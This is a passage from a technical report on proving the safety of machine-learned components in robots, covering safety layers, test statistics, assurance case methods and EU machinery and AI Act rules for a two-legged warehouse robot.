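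|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | 3 m | +1 m/s² | +0.5 m/s², unchanged |
| 3.5 m | 2 m | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s², full braking |

In the last row, the robot needs 1 m to stop and comes to rest exactly 0.5 m from the rack. The method can guarantee this because the limit never requires more than full braking while h is at least zero, so there is always a permitted command.

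The correction also depends on speed. At 0.3 m/s, the robot may keep its speed until it is 0.82 m from the rack, whereas a fixed stop zone designed for 2 m/s would stop it at 1.5 m. The designer can choose a larger α to make the layer intervene later and more abruptly. With α = 4 per second, a robot at 2 m/s may keep its speed until it is 2 m away.

TR 5469 explains why simpler limits often work poorly. If they are too tight, the learned controller ends up imitating the limiter, and the benefit of learning is lost. Fixed limits on the output are also unsuitable for machines with inertia, which do not respond instantly. Barrier functions account for inertia, but their safe sets are typically conservative.

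The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers used to calculate it. If the floor is wet and the brakes achieve only 1 m/s², the robot in the last row hits the rack at 1 m/s. The margin must also allow for delay, since 0.1 s at full speed adds 20 cm to the stopping distance. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 m while it makes a full stop from 2 m/s, and the designer has to subtract that too. The distance and speed must come from sensors with suitable reliability.

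The two-legged robot has no simple value for b, because its braking ability depends on the phase of the step, the load and the floor. The monitor that Sun and colleagues trained estimates which states a humanoid can stop from. A designer could use this estimate to define the safe set, but the layer would then contain a learned component, which would make it a learned safety function.

### The holes in an outer layer

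An outer layer compares measurements with limits, so it can enforce only what somebody has thought of, defined and found a way to measure. Any missing safety function that fails one of these conditions leaves a gap in the layer, however reliable the rest of it is.

| Function | What a conventional layer can enforce | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Detect people | A stop for any object in the scanner's plane | A hand above the plane, or a person behind the carried box |
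| Stay within operating conditions | Limits on light, slope and dust | Scenes that are unfamiliar to the person detector |
| Limit the tasks | A list of skills, and limits on load, force and temperature | Harmful combinations of permitted skills |
| Stop and remain standing | Sending the stop command | Carrying it out |
| Fall away from people | A large enough distance from people | The direction of the fall |
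| Run only the approved software | The comparison of fingerprints | A change of hardware, such as a different camera |

Suppose a layer covers nine hazards and each of its functions fails dangerously 10⁻⁷ times an hour, but a tenth hazard that nobody defined occurs once every 1,000 hours. The combined rate is 9 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻³, or about 10⁻³ per hour. Making the nine functions ten times more reliable would barely change it. The designer would gain far more by finding the tenth hazard, so the list of human duties should come before the choice of architecture.

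A learned component that can only add stops may fill part of the gap left by a missing safety function, and it is worth having even if its miss rate is unknown. However, the designer cannot treat that gap as closed.

The other drawback is frequent stops. If a scanner stopped the warehouse robot for every object that came close enough, and 30 people and vehicles did so each hour, 20-second stops would take up ten minutes of every hour. Ten robots would make 300 stops an hour. If one stop in 10,000 ended in a fall, the fleet would have a fall about every 33 hours.

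Correcting commands early can reduce this number, because the robot slows down before it has to stop. A learned planner that avoids busy aisles can also reduce it. If the two together cut the fleet's stops to 50 an hour, a fall would occur about every 200 hours. But the designer cannot rely on the planner for this improvement in the safety argument without also limiting and verifying what the planner does.

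### The dispute over AI inside safety functions

Standards bodies have gradually moved towards allowing learned safety functions. *AI at work* (2021) reports that a 2020 ISO/IEC document on trustworthy AI referred designers of safety-critical machines only to classic safety functions such as light barriers. By 2024, TR 5469 covered the use of AI inside a safety function, but noted that some standards explicitly forbid it.

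Some safety practitioners want to keep the learned component out of the safety functions. Michael Bearman takes this position in *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026), though he accepts that AI can make warehouses more productive. The best argument for this view is that engineers can review a conventional safety function's rules and calculate its failure rate, but often cannot do either for a learned one.

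IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, recommends caution but does not call for a ban. It warns that AI makes a system more complex, so modifying the system can reduce its integrity. It recommends precaution where the consequences can be severe and the uncertainty is large. Where conventional good practice does not fit, it says developers should justify AI through alternative safety arguments.

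Certifiers are working on ways to assess such arguments. The certifier exida is developing a scheme for safety functions that use machine learning, and at least one learned person detector already has a SIL 1 certificate. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive*, Andrew Johnston of the chip designer Imagination Technologies says work on new standards aims to find a credible way to include AI in a safety argument. Imagination and most of the other companies in the article supply technology for AI-enabled machines, so they benefit if certifiers succeed.

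The car industry is trying both approaches. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a verifiable monitor that detects failures of an AI component and switches to a safe state, and presents this as a path to certification. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles, instead assigns safety requirements to the AI system itself. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains this in a study of battery charge estimation.

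A new international project would set numerical limits for such requirements. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) quotes project researcher Li Bo as saying that an automated car may have at most one failure in 10,000 operating hours, and that developers must divide this rate among its AI subsystems. If five subsystems shared it equally, each could fail once every 50,000 hours. The total of 10⁻⁴ per hour is slightly too high even for PL a. The comparison is rough because many of these failures may not endanger anyone, but machine builders should not use the figure as a target for a protective stop.

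Vendors of dynamic safety layers want to replace fixed fences with limits that software adjusts in real time. In *Rethinking robotic safety* (2026), Amir Sharif argues that safety zones should grow and shrink as robots and people move, because a fixed cage becomes a bottleneck when a robot's tasks keep changing. Sharif is a founder of 3Laws, which sells such software, and sits on the advisory board of the outlet that published the article. The braking example supports his argument, since a slow robot needs far less room than a fast one.

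Sharif is less convincing on cost. He proposes replacing expensive safety-rated components with arrays of varied, cheaper sensors, and cites ISO 13849-1 in support. That standard does let designers build a safety function from ordinary parts, but they still have to show the failure rates, the diagnostics and the protection against common-cause failures. Using three cameras, for example, does not help if they all depend on one lamp and it fails.

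Sharif's view of AI is closer to the practitioners' view than his criticism of existing standards suggests. He wants a predictable safety core that keeps working when AI perception fails. But a moving safety zone around a person depends on detecting that person, so the core needs either conventional sensors, which have known blind spots, or a learned detector inside the safety function.

For a fixed arm or a wheeled truck, keeping AI out of the safety functions mainly reduces productivity, and it is the sensible default until TS 22440 is available and somebody has measured the miss rates. A two-legged robot that relies on a trained balance controller already depends on AI to stop, so the same rule bars it from working within falling distance of people.

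## Building evidence for a function that has no standard

A manufacturer that lets a learned component stop a machine or detect people has to show that doing so is safe enough. Published standards specify most of what the manufacturer must show for a function in the existing catalogue, but for a missing function the manufacturer has to choose the requirement, the test and the pass mark, then persuade an assessor that all three are right.

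### How a missing function weakens the safety argument

A conventional safety function can stop a fixed robot arm whatever its learned controller does, so the arm's safety argument hardly needs to cover the controller. The two-legged warehouse robot has no such safety function.

The requirement "the robot does not fall on people" has no trigger, response time or list of parts, so engineers cannot calculate a PFHD or assign a PL or SIL.

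Even if the manufacturer defines the function, test results can't be judged a pass or a fail until there is an agreed performance figure. Suppose the robot falls in one of 1,000 stops. Assessors may disagree about whether this is acceptable, and there is no published limit they can refer to. Car makers face the same problem. O’Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, notes that the specification ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open how a developer demonstrates an acceptable level of risk.

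Without a common test method, two laboratories can get different results for the same robot. One might push it from behind while it stands and see no falls in 30 trials, while the other might push it sideways in mid-step and see six. Both results would be correct, but a buyer could not use results like these to compare two robots. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) lists missing test standards among the reasons developers find it hard to justify that they have tested enough.

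The whole burden then falls on the learned controller. The assessor has to be convinced that it behaves well in every situation the robot may meet, and two of the usual ways of checking software do not help:

- **Tracing requirements to code.** In a conventional program, an engineer can point to the lines that prevent a further step after a stop command. A trained network has no such lines, because its behaviour depends on all its weights together.
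- **Measuring code coverage.** This is the share of the program that the tests have executed, and it reveals functions that nobody tested or asked for. A typical neural network performs the same calculations on every image, so a single test picture can produce almost full coverage.

Some researchers measure test coverage by counting active neurons instead of executed lines. Bensalem and colleagues warn that such measures may be unrelated to the property under test, because a neuron, unlike a program variable, has no clear meaning.

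According to the National Academies, the training examples for a learned component take the place of a written specification. That specification is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible input. The component can also learn the wrong pattern from the examples, as when a system that distinguished bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Reading the code would not have revealed this, but testers can find such errors by changing the backgrounds.

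### How many clean trials a claim needs

Since reviewers can learn little from the code, they depend heavily on tests. Suppose a function fails with probability p each time it has to act, and testers run n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

If the true failure probability were higher than this limit, n clean trials in a row would happen less than one time in 20. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

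| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

The robot in the Siemens test cell could therefore still fail in more than one stop in five, even though all twelve test stops succeeded. The test plan calls for 20 to 30 trials per scenario. If all of them succeed, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall to 14% with 20 trials or 10% with 30.

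The person detector may miss at most one in ten million approaches, and to show this its manufacturer would need about 30 million approaches without a miss. At ten approaches an hour, that takes three million hours. The PL d limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours leads to the same figure, because after T hours without a failure the upper bound on the hourly failure rate is about 3/T. A robot that works 2,000 hours a year would need 1,500 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would need a year and a half, during which nobody could change the detector. A single miss would raise the requirement from 30 million to about 47 million approaches.

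Conventional functions avoid this problem because engineers can calculate their reliability from the failure rates of their parts. Without that calculation, demonstrating the emergency stop's PFHD of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ would take about 400 million failure-free hours. A trained network does not consist of parts with known failure rates, so engineers cannot calculate its reliability this way.

The formula also assumes independent trials that resemble the robot's real work. Suppose the detector's misses depend on the combination of person, clothing and posture, and the 30 million approaches contain only 500 such combinations. Repeated tests of one combination provide little evidence about the others. If the 500 are a random sample of those that occur at work, the limit on the share of combinations the detector always misses is 3/500, or 0.6%.

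Testers can run fewer trials by concentrating on difficult cases. Suppose one approach in 1,000 involves a kneeling person and the detector misses only kneeling people. Then 30,000 tests with kneeling people and no misses are enough to support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 for kneeling people, or one in ten million across all approaches. The National Academies describes a similar approach, in which developers divide the operating conditions into scenarios and set an accuracy target for each. This works only if testers know where the detector fails. If it also misses people in fire protection suits, the calculation is wrong.

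Adding a second channel can also reduce the number of trials needed. If two independent detectors each miss one approach in 3,200, both will miss the same approach about once in ten million. Roughly 9,500 trials per detector without a miss would support the individual miss rates, but they would not show that the detectors are independent. To test independence directly, the manufacturer would have to look for approaches that both detectors miss, which again takes 30 million trials.

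### What simulation, fault injection and field data add

Other kinds of evidence can reach situations that ordinary tests do not, but each needs its own assumption.

| Evidence | What it adds | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Many trials, including dangerous and rare ones | The simulated robot fails where the real one would |
| Fault injection | The reaction to a broken sensor, a delayed message or a frozen picture | The list of faults is complete, and real faults behave like the injected ones |
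| Field data | Real people, floors and loads | Future work resembles past work, the software stays the same, and somebody records every failure |
| Mathematical proof | A result for every case within a model | The model matches the machine and its surroundings |

The assumption behind simulation is hard to test. Suppose the manufacturer repeats 300 simulated stops on the real robot, and it never falls where the simulated robot stayed up. By the same formula, up to 1% of real stops could still end in a fall that the simulator does not predict. Thirty million more simulated stops would not lower this limit. The manufacturer would need a separate reason, such as one based on the physics of the foot and the floor, to believe that these unpredicted falls are much rarer.

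Simulation is better at finding failures than at proving their absence. The National Academies calls for detailed virtual copies of machines and their surroundings, with physical test sites to check them. A simulated radar, for example, should produce the ghost objects that reflections create in a real one. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) recommends moving gradually from simulation to the road, improving both the simulator and the vehicle along the way.

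Fault injection suits the conventional parts of a function. Technicians can unplug a sensor or delay a radio message and check that the robot stops in time. Fault injection reveals little about functional insufficiencies, such as a detector failing to detect a kneeling worker, because these can occur when no component is faulty.

Field data from one site may not apply to another. O'Brien describes a method in which testers measure the failure rate in each context and weight it by how often that context occurs at the new site.

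### An assurance case for one missing function

An assurance case, which many authors call a safety case, brings such evidence together. The following sketch covers the warehouse robot's most basic missing function, which is to stop and stay standing.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | After a stop command, the robot comes to rest within one second and stands until someone resets it. It fails to do so in at most one of 10,000 stops. |
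| Operating conditions | A flat, dry floor with the tested covering; speed up to 1 m/s; a box of up to 15 kg; enough battery charge; the approved software; nobody within falling distance |
| Argument | The command reaches the balance controller. The controller can stop the robot from any phase of the step with any permitted load. The robot then stays on its feet. |
| Evidence | A PFHD for the chain up to the safety controller; fault injection on the radio link and the robot's computer; 30,000 real stops without a failure, with random timing, speed and load |

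The test is feasible because ten robots can finish it in 100 hours if each trial takes two minutes, including a minute of standing. For a limit of one in ten million, the same robots would have to stop and start around the clock for more than 11 years.

At ten stops an hour, the weaker figure of one failure in 10,000 stops means one failure every 1,000 hours, which is 1,000 times the PL d limit. The case therefore assumes that nobody is within falling distance, and a different safety function has to ensure this. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) recommend building cases from modules in this way, so that an assumption in one module becomes a claim in another. Some assumptions restrict how people work. For example, if an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat, the operating company may have to ban clothing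 that hides that heat.

Several doubts remain, and the case should list them:

- The safety line that catches the robot during tests may help it balance. Three hundred clean stops without the line would limit this effect only to 1%.
- Motors may overheat if the robot has to stand for an hour. A one-minute test cannot show this.
- Worn joints may make stops less reliable. The manufacturer can repeat the test with robots near the end of their service life.
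- Someone may break the rules and bump into the stopped robot. There is no agreed push test that would show how much it withstands.
- The testers may have avoided awkward loads without noticing. A separate team could choose the loads, since the National Academies recommends that the people who verify a learned component collect their own data.

Ullrich and colleagues point out that further training makes earlier validation obsolete. After an update to the balance controller, the manufacturer would therefore have to repeat the 30,000 stops or explain why the earlier results still apply.

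### Published methods for writing such cases

In the ExamAI project, Adler and Klaes discussed assurance cases with companies, accident insurers and standards experts in Germany. The proposal to use assurance cases dates from 2022, before the EU adopted the Machinery Regulation and before TR 5469 appeared. It responded to the tables in functional safety standards that assign software measures to each SIL. Those tables include no required level of effectiveness for the measures, so nobody can show that a new measure for AI is as good as an old one for conventional software.

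Adler and Klaes also argued that learned models cannot reach the target figures. They compared typical misclassification rates of one in ten to one in 1,000 with SIL 4, which allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. This comparison is misleading for machines because machinery standards do not use SIL 4. The real obstacle for a robot working among staff is that its safety functions have to act many times an hour.

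The safety argument starts by showing that conventional software could hardly replace the learned model. The developer then limits the consequences of the model's failures, for example with plausibility checks. Finally, the developer shows that the failure probability is as low as reasonably practicable and also meets a numerical target. Having to justify using a learned model at all is still a useful discipline.

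AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for building the safety case for a single learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a template for part of the safety argument, and the whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking in cars. A designer can use that paper as a model for a person detector's safety case.

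AMLAS needs the machine's safety requirements and acceptable risk as inputs, so it cannot be used to identify a missing function or decide how well that function must perform. It also focuses on components that learn from labelled examples before delivery. Many balance controllers instead learn by trial and error in simulation, and AMLAS says its guidance will probably help with these mainly on requirements and data.

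SACE, also from York, covers the whole autonomous machine in eight stages. It derives the requirements for safe operation from the machine's surroundings and the hazardous situations, which can lead a designer to a missing function. In one stage, the developer has to show that the machine recognises when it is outside its operating conditions, has a strategy for minimising the risk, and leaves and re-enters those conditions safely.

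The current version of SACE (July 2026) still assumes that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" exists. Hawkins and colleagues explain that the definition depends on ethics, law and how people perceive risk, which they leave to other guidance. SACE also applies to a single machine rather than a cooperating fleet, and does not cover safety management during operation.

UL 4600, the *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case for the entire product. It contains long lists of prompts that remind developers of topics to address. UL wrote them for light road vehicles and did not try to cover other machines as thoroughly. The third edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The designer of a walking robot can use the general prompts but should add others, for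 example on falls, dropped loads and standing when the battery is low.

| Method | Main use for the warehouse robot | What the designer still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| ExamAI | Justifying why a function needs a learned model | The target failure probability |
| AMLAS | Evidence for the person detector | The function and its acceptable risk |
| SACE | Deriving functions from hazardous situations | A definition of "sufficiently safe" |
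| UL 4600 | Checking the case for omissions | Prompts for hazards that cars do not have |

SACE is the best starting point for the warehouse robot, with AMLAS for its person detector. None of the four methods provides a pass mark. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) expect a combination of new methods to close only part of the gap to conventional systems.

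### Whether assurance cases catch errors

There is little evidence on whether assurance cases reveal important errors. *Safety Cases*, a paper by York researchers, discusses which needs these cases meet, how they meet them, and what kind of study could measure their benefit. Companies rarely publish their cases, so outsiders can seldom check whether a case led to a safer design.

The available studies mostly concern how people write and review assurance cases. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners. Some valued open discussion between reviewers and authors, while five described checking whether the supporting claims justify the conclusion at each step of the argument. Many reviewers used checklists, often drawn from UL 4600. The study also notes that practitioners have no criterion for when a case is complete.

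*LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes how reviewers of long safety cases may have to search hundreds of pages for the argument, and may end up checking the presentation instead of the reasoning. Safety cases can also be biased. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that research has shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a case without favouring evidence that the machine is safe.

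Listing doubts is a sensible precaution against this bias, but authors often omit them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of publications for doubts that could defeat a safety argument and frequently found partial assurance cases that mentioned none.

An assessor also cannot replace judgement with a confidence score. Adler and Klaes cite a review that found no plausible justification for using such scores to decide whether a critical system may operate. They concede that two auditors may reach different conclusions about the same case, and that few people know both safety engineering and data science well enough to audit such a case.

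A direct experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could plant known errors in several assurance cases, such as a test on the wrong floor or a missing hazard, and count how many each reviewer finds. Until someone runs this experiment for learned controllers, an assessor should use an assurance case to expose weak evidence and give the case no credit beyond the evidence it contains.

### What the National Academies found

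In 2025 a committee of the US National Academies reported on machine learning in safety-critical systems, based on the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. It concluded that learned components fall short of safety standards because their statistical assumptions neglect rare events, and that developers cannot verify some of the necessary assumptions before deployment. For example, a test with unfamiliar objects is valid only if those objects are representative of the ones the machine will encounter later.

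The National Academies illustrates the gap by comparing an image classifier that is right 97.0% of the time with a common safety target of one error in a billion. The comparison is loose, because the classifier's result comes from a 2019 paper and concerns single images, whereas the target applies to a complete system. Even so, engineers have to make the system more reliable than its learned components, for example by adding radar or by having the system react cautiously when a component is uncertain.

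The National Academies committee found that governments have made progress with general guidance on AI, but that this guidance does not meet the strict demands of safety-critical systems. It calls for new standards, regulations and test methods, both cross-industry and industry-specific, that fit together. It also wants manufacturers to demonstrate safety before a machine goes into broad use, and an independent body to investigate accidents and near misses afterwards. The gap in standards remains for walking robots in December 2026, because the relevant ISO standard is only a draft.

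### Can a safety record replace the proof?

One objection to this work is that the public cares about injuries, not individual functions, so nobody needs to prove how each function behaves if a fleet injures fewer people than human workers do. A fleet's record does have an advantage over an assurance case, because it includes hazards that nobody thought of.

An injury-free record is weak evidence unless the fleet is very large. Suppose 100 robots work 2,000 hours each without injuring anyone. The 95% upper limit on the injury rate is 3/200,000, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If one fall in 100 injures somebody, the same record is compatible with 1.5 × 10⁻³ falls per hour, or one every 670 hours. The manufacturer would therefore learn much more from counting falls and near misses than from counting injuries.

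A record also becomes available only after people have been exposed to the risk, and it may not apply to the next software version. An average can hide a serious defect, since a fleet with few accidents overall might still regularly endanger people who kneel. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, report a proposal by Koopman and Widen to define safety for autonomous systems as meeting a set of constraints rather than reducing overall risk. On that view, preventing many accidents elsewhere does not make up for a robot's regular failure to detect kneeling workers.

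Field records are better used to check an assurance case. Adler and Klaes suggest attaching measurable indicators to its claims and assumptions. For the stop function, the manufacturer could track falls per 10,000 stops and how often someone comes within falling distance. If either rate exceeds its assumed value, the case is wrong and the manufacturer has to act before anyone is hurt.

### Would early standards freeze poor designs?

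Standards can also come too early. If a committee wrote detailed rules for walking robots now, it might require a particular way of kneeling or set of sensors, and a better design would fail to comply. There is also little proof that detailed rules would help. Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work.

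Standards writers are wary of restricting the technology too much. Novanta says that the group drafting the ISO standard for walking robots wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technology. Koopman, who led the development of UL 4600, told Underwriters Laboratories that the safety-case approach helps ensure safety without overly constraining a fast-changing technology.

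The drawback of this flexibility is that, without a common test for the outcome, each manufacturer chooses its own evidence. A standard could set a test method, which constrains designs much less than a design rule does. It could specify how hard to push the robot, in which phases of the step and with which loads, and require the manufacturer to publish the number of falls. The same test would apply to robots with any number of legs and any kind of controller.

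Tests can still distort designs if manufacturers optimise for them. A robot might withstand the standard push to the chest but fall over when somebody bumps into its arm. The National Academies suggests that experts regularly update and randomise test scenarios so that developers cannot tailor a system to them. It also proposes using guidance documents until standards are ready.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to prescribe designs, and perhaps to delay pass marks until results from several robots are available. It should not delay common tests, because a committee needs comparable results to choose a sensible pass mark.

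## Getting the machine approved while standards are missing

A manufacturer who wants to sell a walking robot in 2027 cannot wait for common tests. In the European Union, the manufacturer may sell a machine even when a standard is missing. Most machines do not need an authority's approval in advance. The manufacturer assesses the machine, signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and takes responsibility. But without a standard the manufacturer has more to prove, and some machines then need an outside assessor. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, sets these rules from 20 January 2027.

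### When an outside body has to assess the machine

The outside assessor is a notified body, a testing organisation that a member state has authorised for this work. Whether the manufacturer needs one depends on Annex I, which lists machines with a serious inherent risk in two parts. The European Union sets a route for each case:

| Position of the machine | Who assesses it | Effect of a missing harmonised standard |
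|---|---|---|
| Not in Annex I | The manufacturer | Same route, but no presumption of conformity |
| Annex I, Part B | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards or common specifications cover all relevant requirements | A notified body has to assess it |
| Annex I, Part A | Always a notified body | Same route, but the notified body has no agreed test |

*Regulation on machinery products* (European Parliament, 2023) lists six categories in Part A. Four are conventional, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. A camera sensor that uses machine learning in this way counts as a safety component if it is sold separately and as an embedded system if it is built into a robot.

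Part A does not list walking robots as such. It covers a robot only if a learned system ensures one of the robot's safety functions. A manufacturer who leaves out person detection may therefore face less outside scrutiny than one who adds a learned detector. The robot without a detector must still meet the regulation's safety requirements, but nobody outside the company has to check this before the robot is sold.

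Missing standards are one reason for putting a high-risk category in Part A, and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology is another. The Commission can move a category to Part B later, so good standards for learned safety functions could eventually make self-assessment possible. It could also add walking robots to the list, but it has to consider accident data for at least the preceding four years, and few of these robots have been in use that long.

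The outside check is also narrow. In the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), the notified bodies agreed to assess only the embedded learned system, not the complete machine. For the warehouse robot, that system could include the person detector and the balance controller. The manufacturer alone would still be responsible for checking whether the gripper holds on to its box during a stop.

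A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years from its date of issue. Notified bodies can issue certificates before 20 January 2027, but manufacturers can use them only from that day, so a certificate issued in July 2026 is usable for at most about four and a half years. Manufacturers of older designs can keep their certificates under the previous law, the Machinery Directive, until the certificates expire. According to the European Commission, these manufacturers can add a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety, cybersecurity or both.

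### Two readings of "self-evolving behaviour"

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term could cover only systems that keep learning in operation, or also systems that learned from data before delivery and have not changed since.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for the wide reading. Most learned systems run with fixed parameters, but their behaviour comes from training and can be hard to predict. Intertek would gain business from this reading, but the argument has some merit because the narrow reading would leave the two categories covering hardly any machines now on sale.

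The ordinary meaning of "evolving" favours the narrow reading, as does Annex III, which requires manufacturers to assess hazards that may arise during the machine's life from the intended evolution of its behaviour. A frozen network does not evolve after the sale. The wide reading also lacks a clear lower limit. If training before delivery is enough, a braking curve that engineers fitted to measured stopping distances might also count.

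| System in the warehouse robot | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen balance controller that carries out the stop | Self-assessment | Notified body |
| Frozen person detector | Self-assessment | Notified body |
| Person detector that keeps learning at work | Notified body | Notified body |
| Route planner without a safety function | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| Written program that checks the task list | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |

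The Commission's unfinished guide to the regulation may eventually favor one interpretation, but IBF Solutions points out that the guide will not be binding, so a court could still decide differently.

Until then, the wide reading is the safer assumption. A manufacturer who wrongly follows the narrow reading has sold robots without a mandatory certificate and may have to withdraw them, while one who wrongly follows the wide reading has gone through an unnecessary assessment. However, the manufacturer can't choose EU type-examination voluntarily, because the regulation prescribes self-assessment for machines outside Annex I. The technical file should therefore explain why the system belongs in Part A, and the manufacturer should settle this with the notified body before testing begins.

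### What to show without a harmonised standard

Without a harmonised standard and its presumption of conformity, the manufacturer has to show directly how the machine meets each relevant requirement in Annex III. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to avoid liability by basing the risk assessment on current technical standards and also considering the state of science and technology. For a walking robot, that includes research showing that whether a stop succeeds depends on the phase of the step. A manufacturer who has tested stops only from a standstill would find it hard to defend the result.

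The manufacturer first finds out what the existing standards cover. The Commission's reviewers have examined around 670 of them for use under the new regulation. CEN-CENELEC is also changing Annex Z, the part of a European standard that links its clauses to the law, so that it lists every essential requirement. A manufacturer can then see which requirements a standard leaves out. For each missing requirement, the technical file needs the function's five parts, a test, a pass mark and an argument justifying all three, for example in an assurance case.

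EN 50742, a standard on protecting control systems against corruption, may soon narrow one gap. CEN-CENELEC planned to publish it in October 2026. It could provide part of the check that a robot runs only its approved software, but it would not show whether that software balances the robot well.

The Commission can also write common specifications if the standards bodies miss their deadline and no suitable standard is expected soon. These specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The standards bodies have already missed the January 2026 deadline for some of the requested standards.

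Two definitions in the regulation fit learned systems badly:

- **Source code.** Authorities may ask for the source code or programming logic if they need it to check conformity. The European Union defines source code as text in a programming language that people can understand. Millions of trained weights hardly fit that description. The manufacturer should therefore also keep the weights, the training data and the test results for the ten years during which authorities may ask for the technical documentation.
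- **Substantial modification.** Someone who changes a machine in a way the manufacturer did not plan can take on the manufacturer's duties. This happens if the change creates or increases a risk and requires either new guards that alter the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. A customer who retrains the balance controller so that the robot needs a wider stance could become its legal manufacturer. If the retrained robot simply falls more often and nobody adds a protective measure, the definition is harder to apply.

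These duties apply even if the seller calls the sale a pilot project. The regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, but a trial in a customer's warehouse is not laboratory use.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Learned safety systems in machinery were due to fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" systems on, for example, training data, human oversight and accuracy. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed this when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so only the rule that defines high-risk systems, a new article on real-world testing and some final provisions still apply directly to machinery.

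In exchange, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which it adopts itself unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

| Period | Law | AI-specific duties for a learned safety system |
|---|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | Machinery Directive | None |
| From 20 January 2027 until the delegated acts apply | Machinery Regulation | Task and movement limits, recording and correction, if the system is self-evolving |
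| From 2 August 2028 at the latest | Machinery Regulation with an extended Annex III | Also data quality, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after the sale and incident reports, if the system is high-risk |

Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act and presume conformity. The Commission also plans a separate request for standards on AI-enabled machinery, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

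The undefined term "self-evolving" also affects which AI systems are high-risk. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product requires third-party assessment. The Omnibus is fairly clear that safety components include any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, such as the balance controller of a robot working among staff, but not AI used solely for convenience or to optimise performance. But if "self-evolving" is read narrowly, a robot with a frozen controller needs no third-party assessment, so the controller would not be high-risk and the new requirements would not apply to it.

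Ahmadi and Haas (2026) report that the Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026. These guidelines create no new duties and predate the adoption of the Omnibus. The safest way to close the gap would be to define "self-evolving" in the regulation itself.

### The dispute over the change

The European Trade Union Confederation opposes the move. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose AI should brake for people but fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind a stack of boxes. The driver brakes just in time. Afterwards nobody can establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system caused the failure, because there is no record. Ståhl and Romani fear that the Commission will transfer a weaker version of the AI Act's safeguards. They point out that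 standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

The legislators wanted to avoid overlaps and simplify the law while keeping the level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the result for machinery as "no overlapping rules". The measure passed with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. According to Ståhl and Romani, parts of the machinery industry had lobbied for simpler compliance, citing competitiveness. The practical argument is that the maker of a learned person detector would otherwise have to meet two sets of requirements for one stop function, with standards from different committees.

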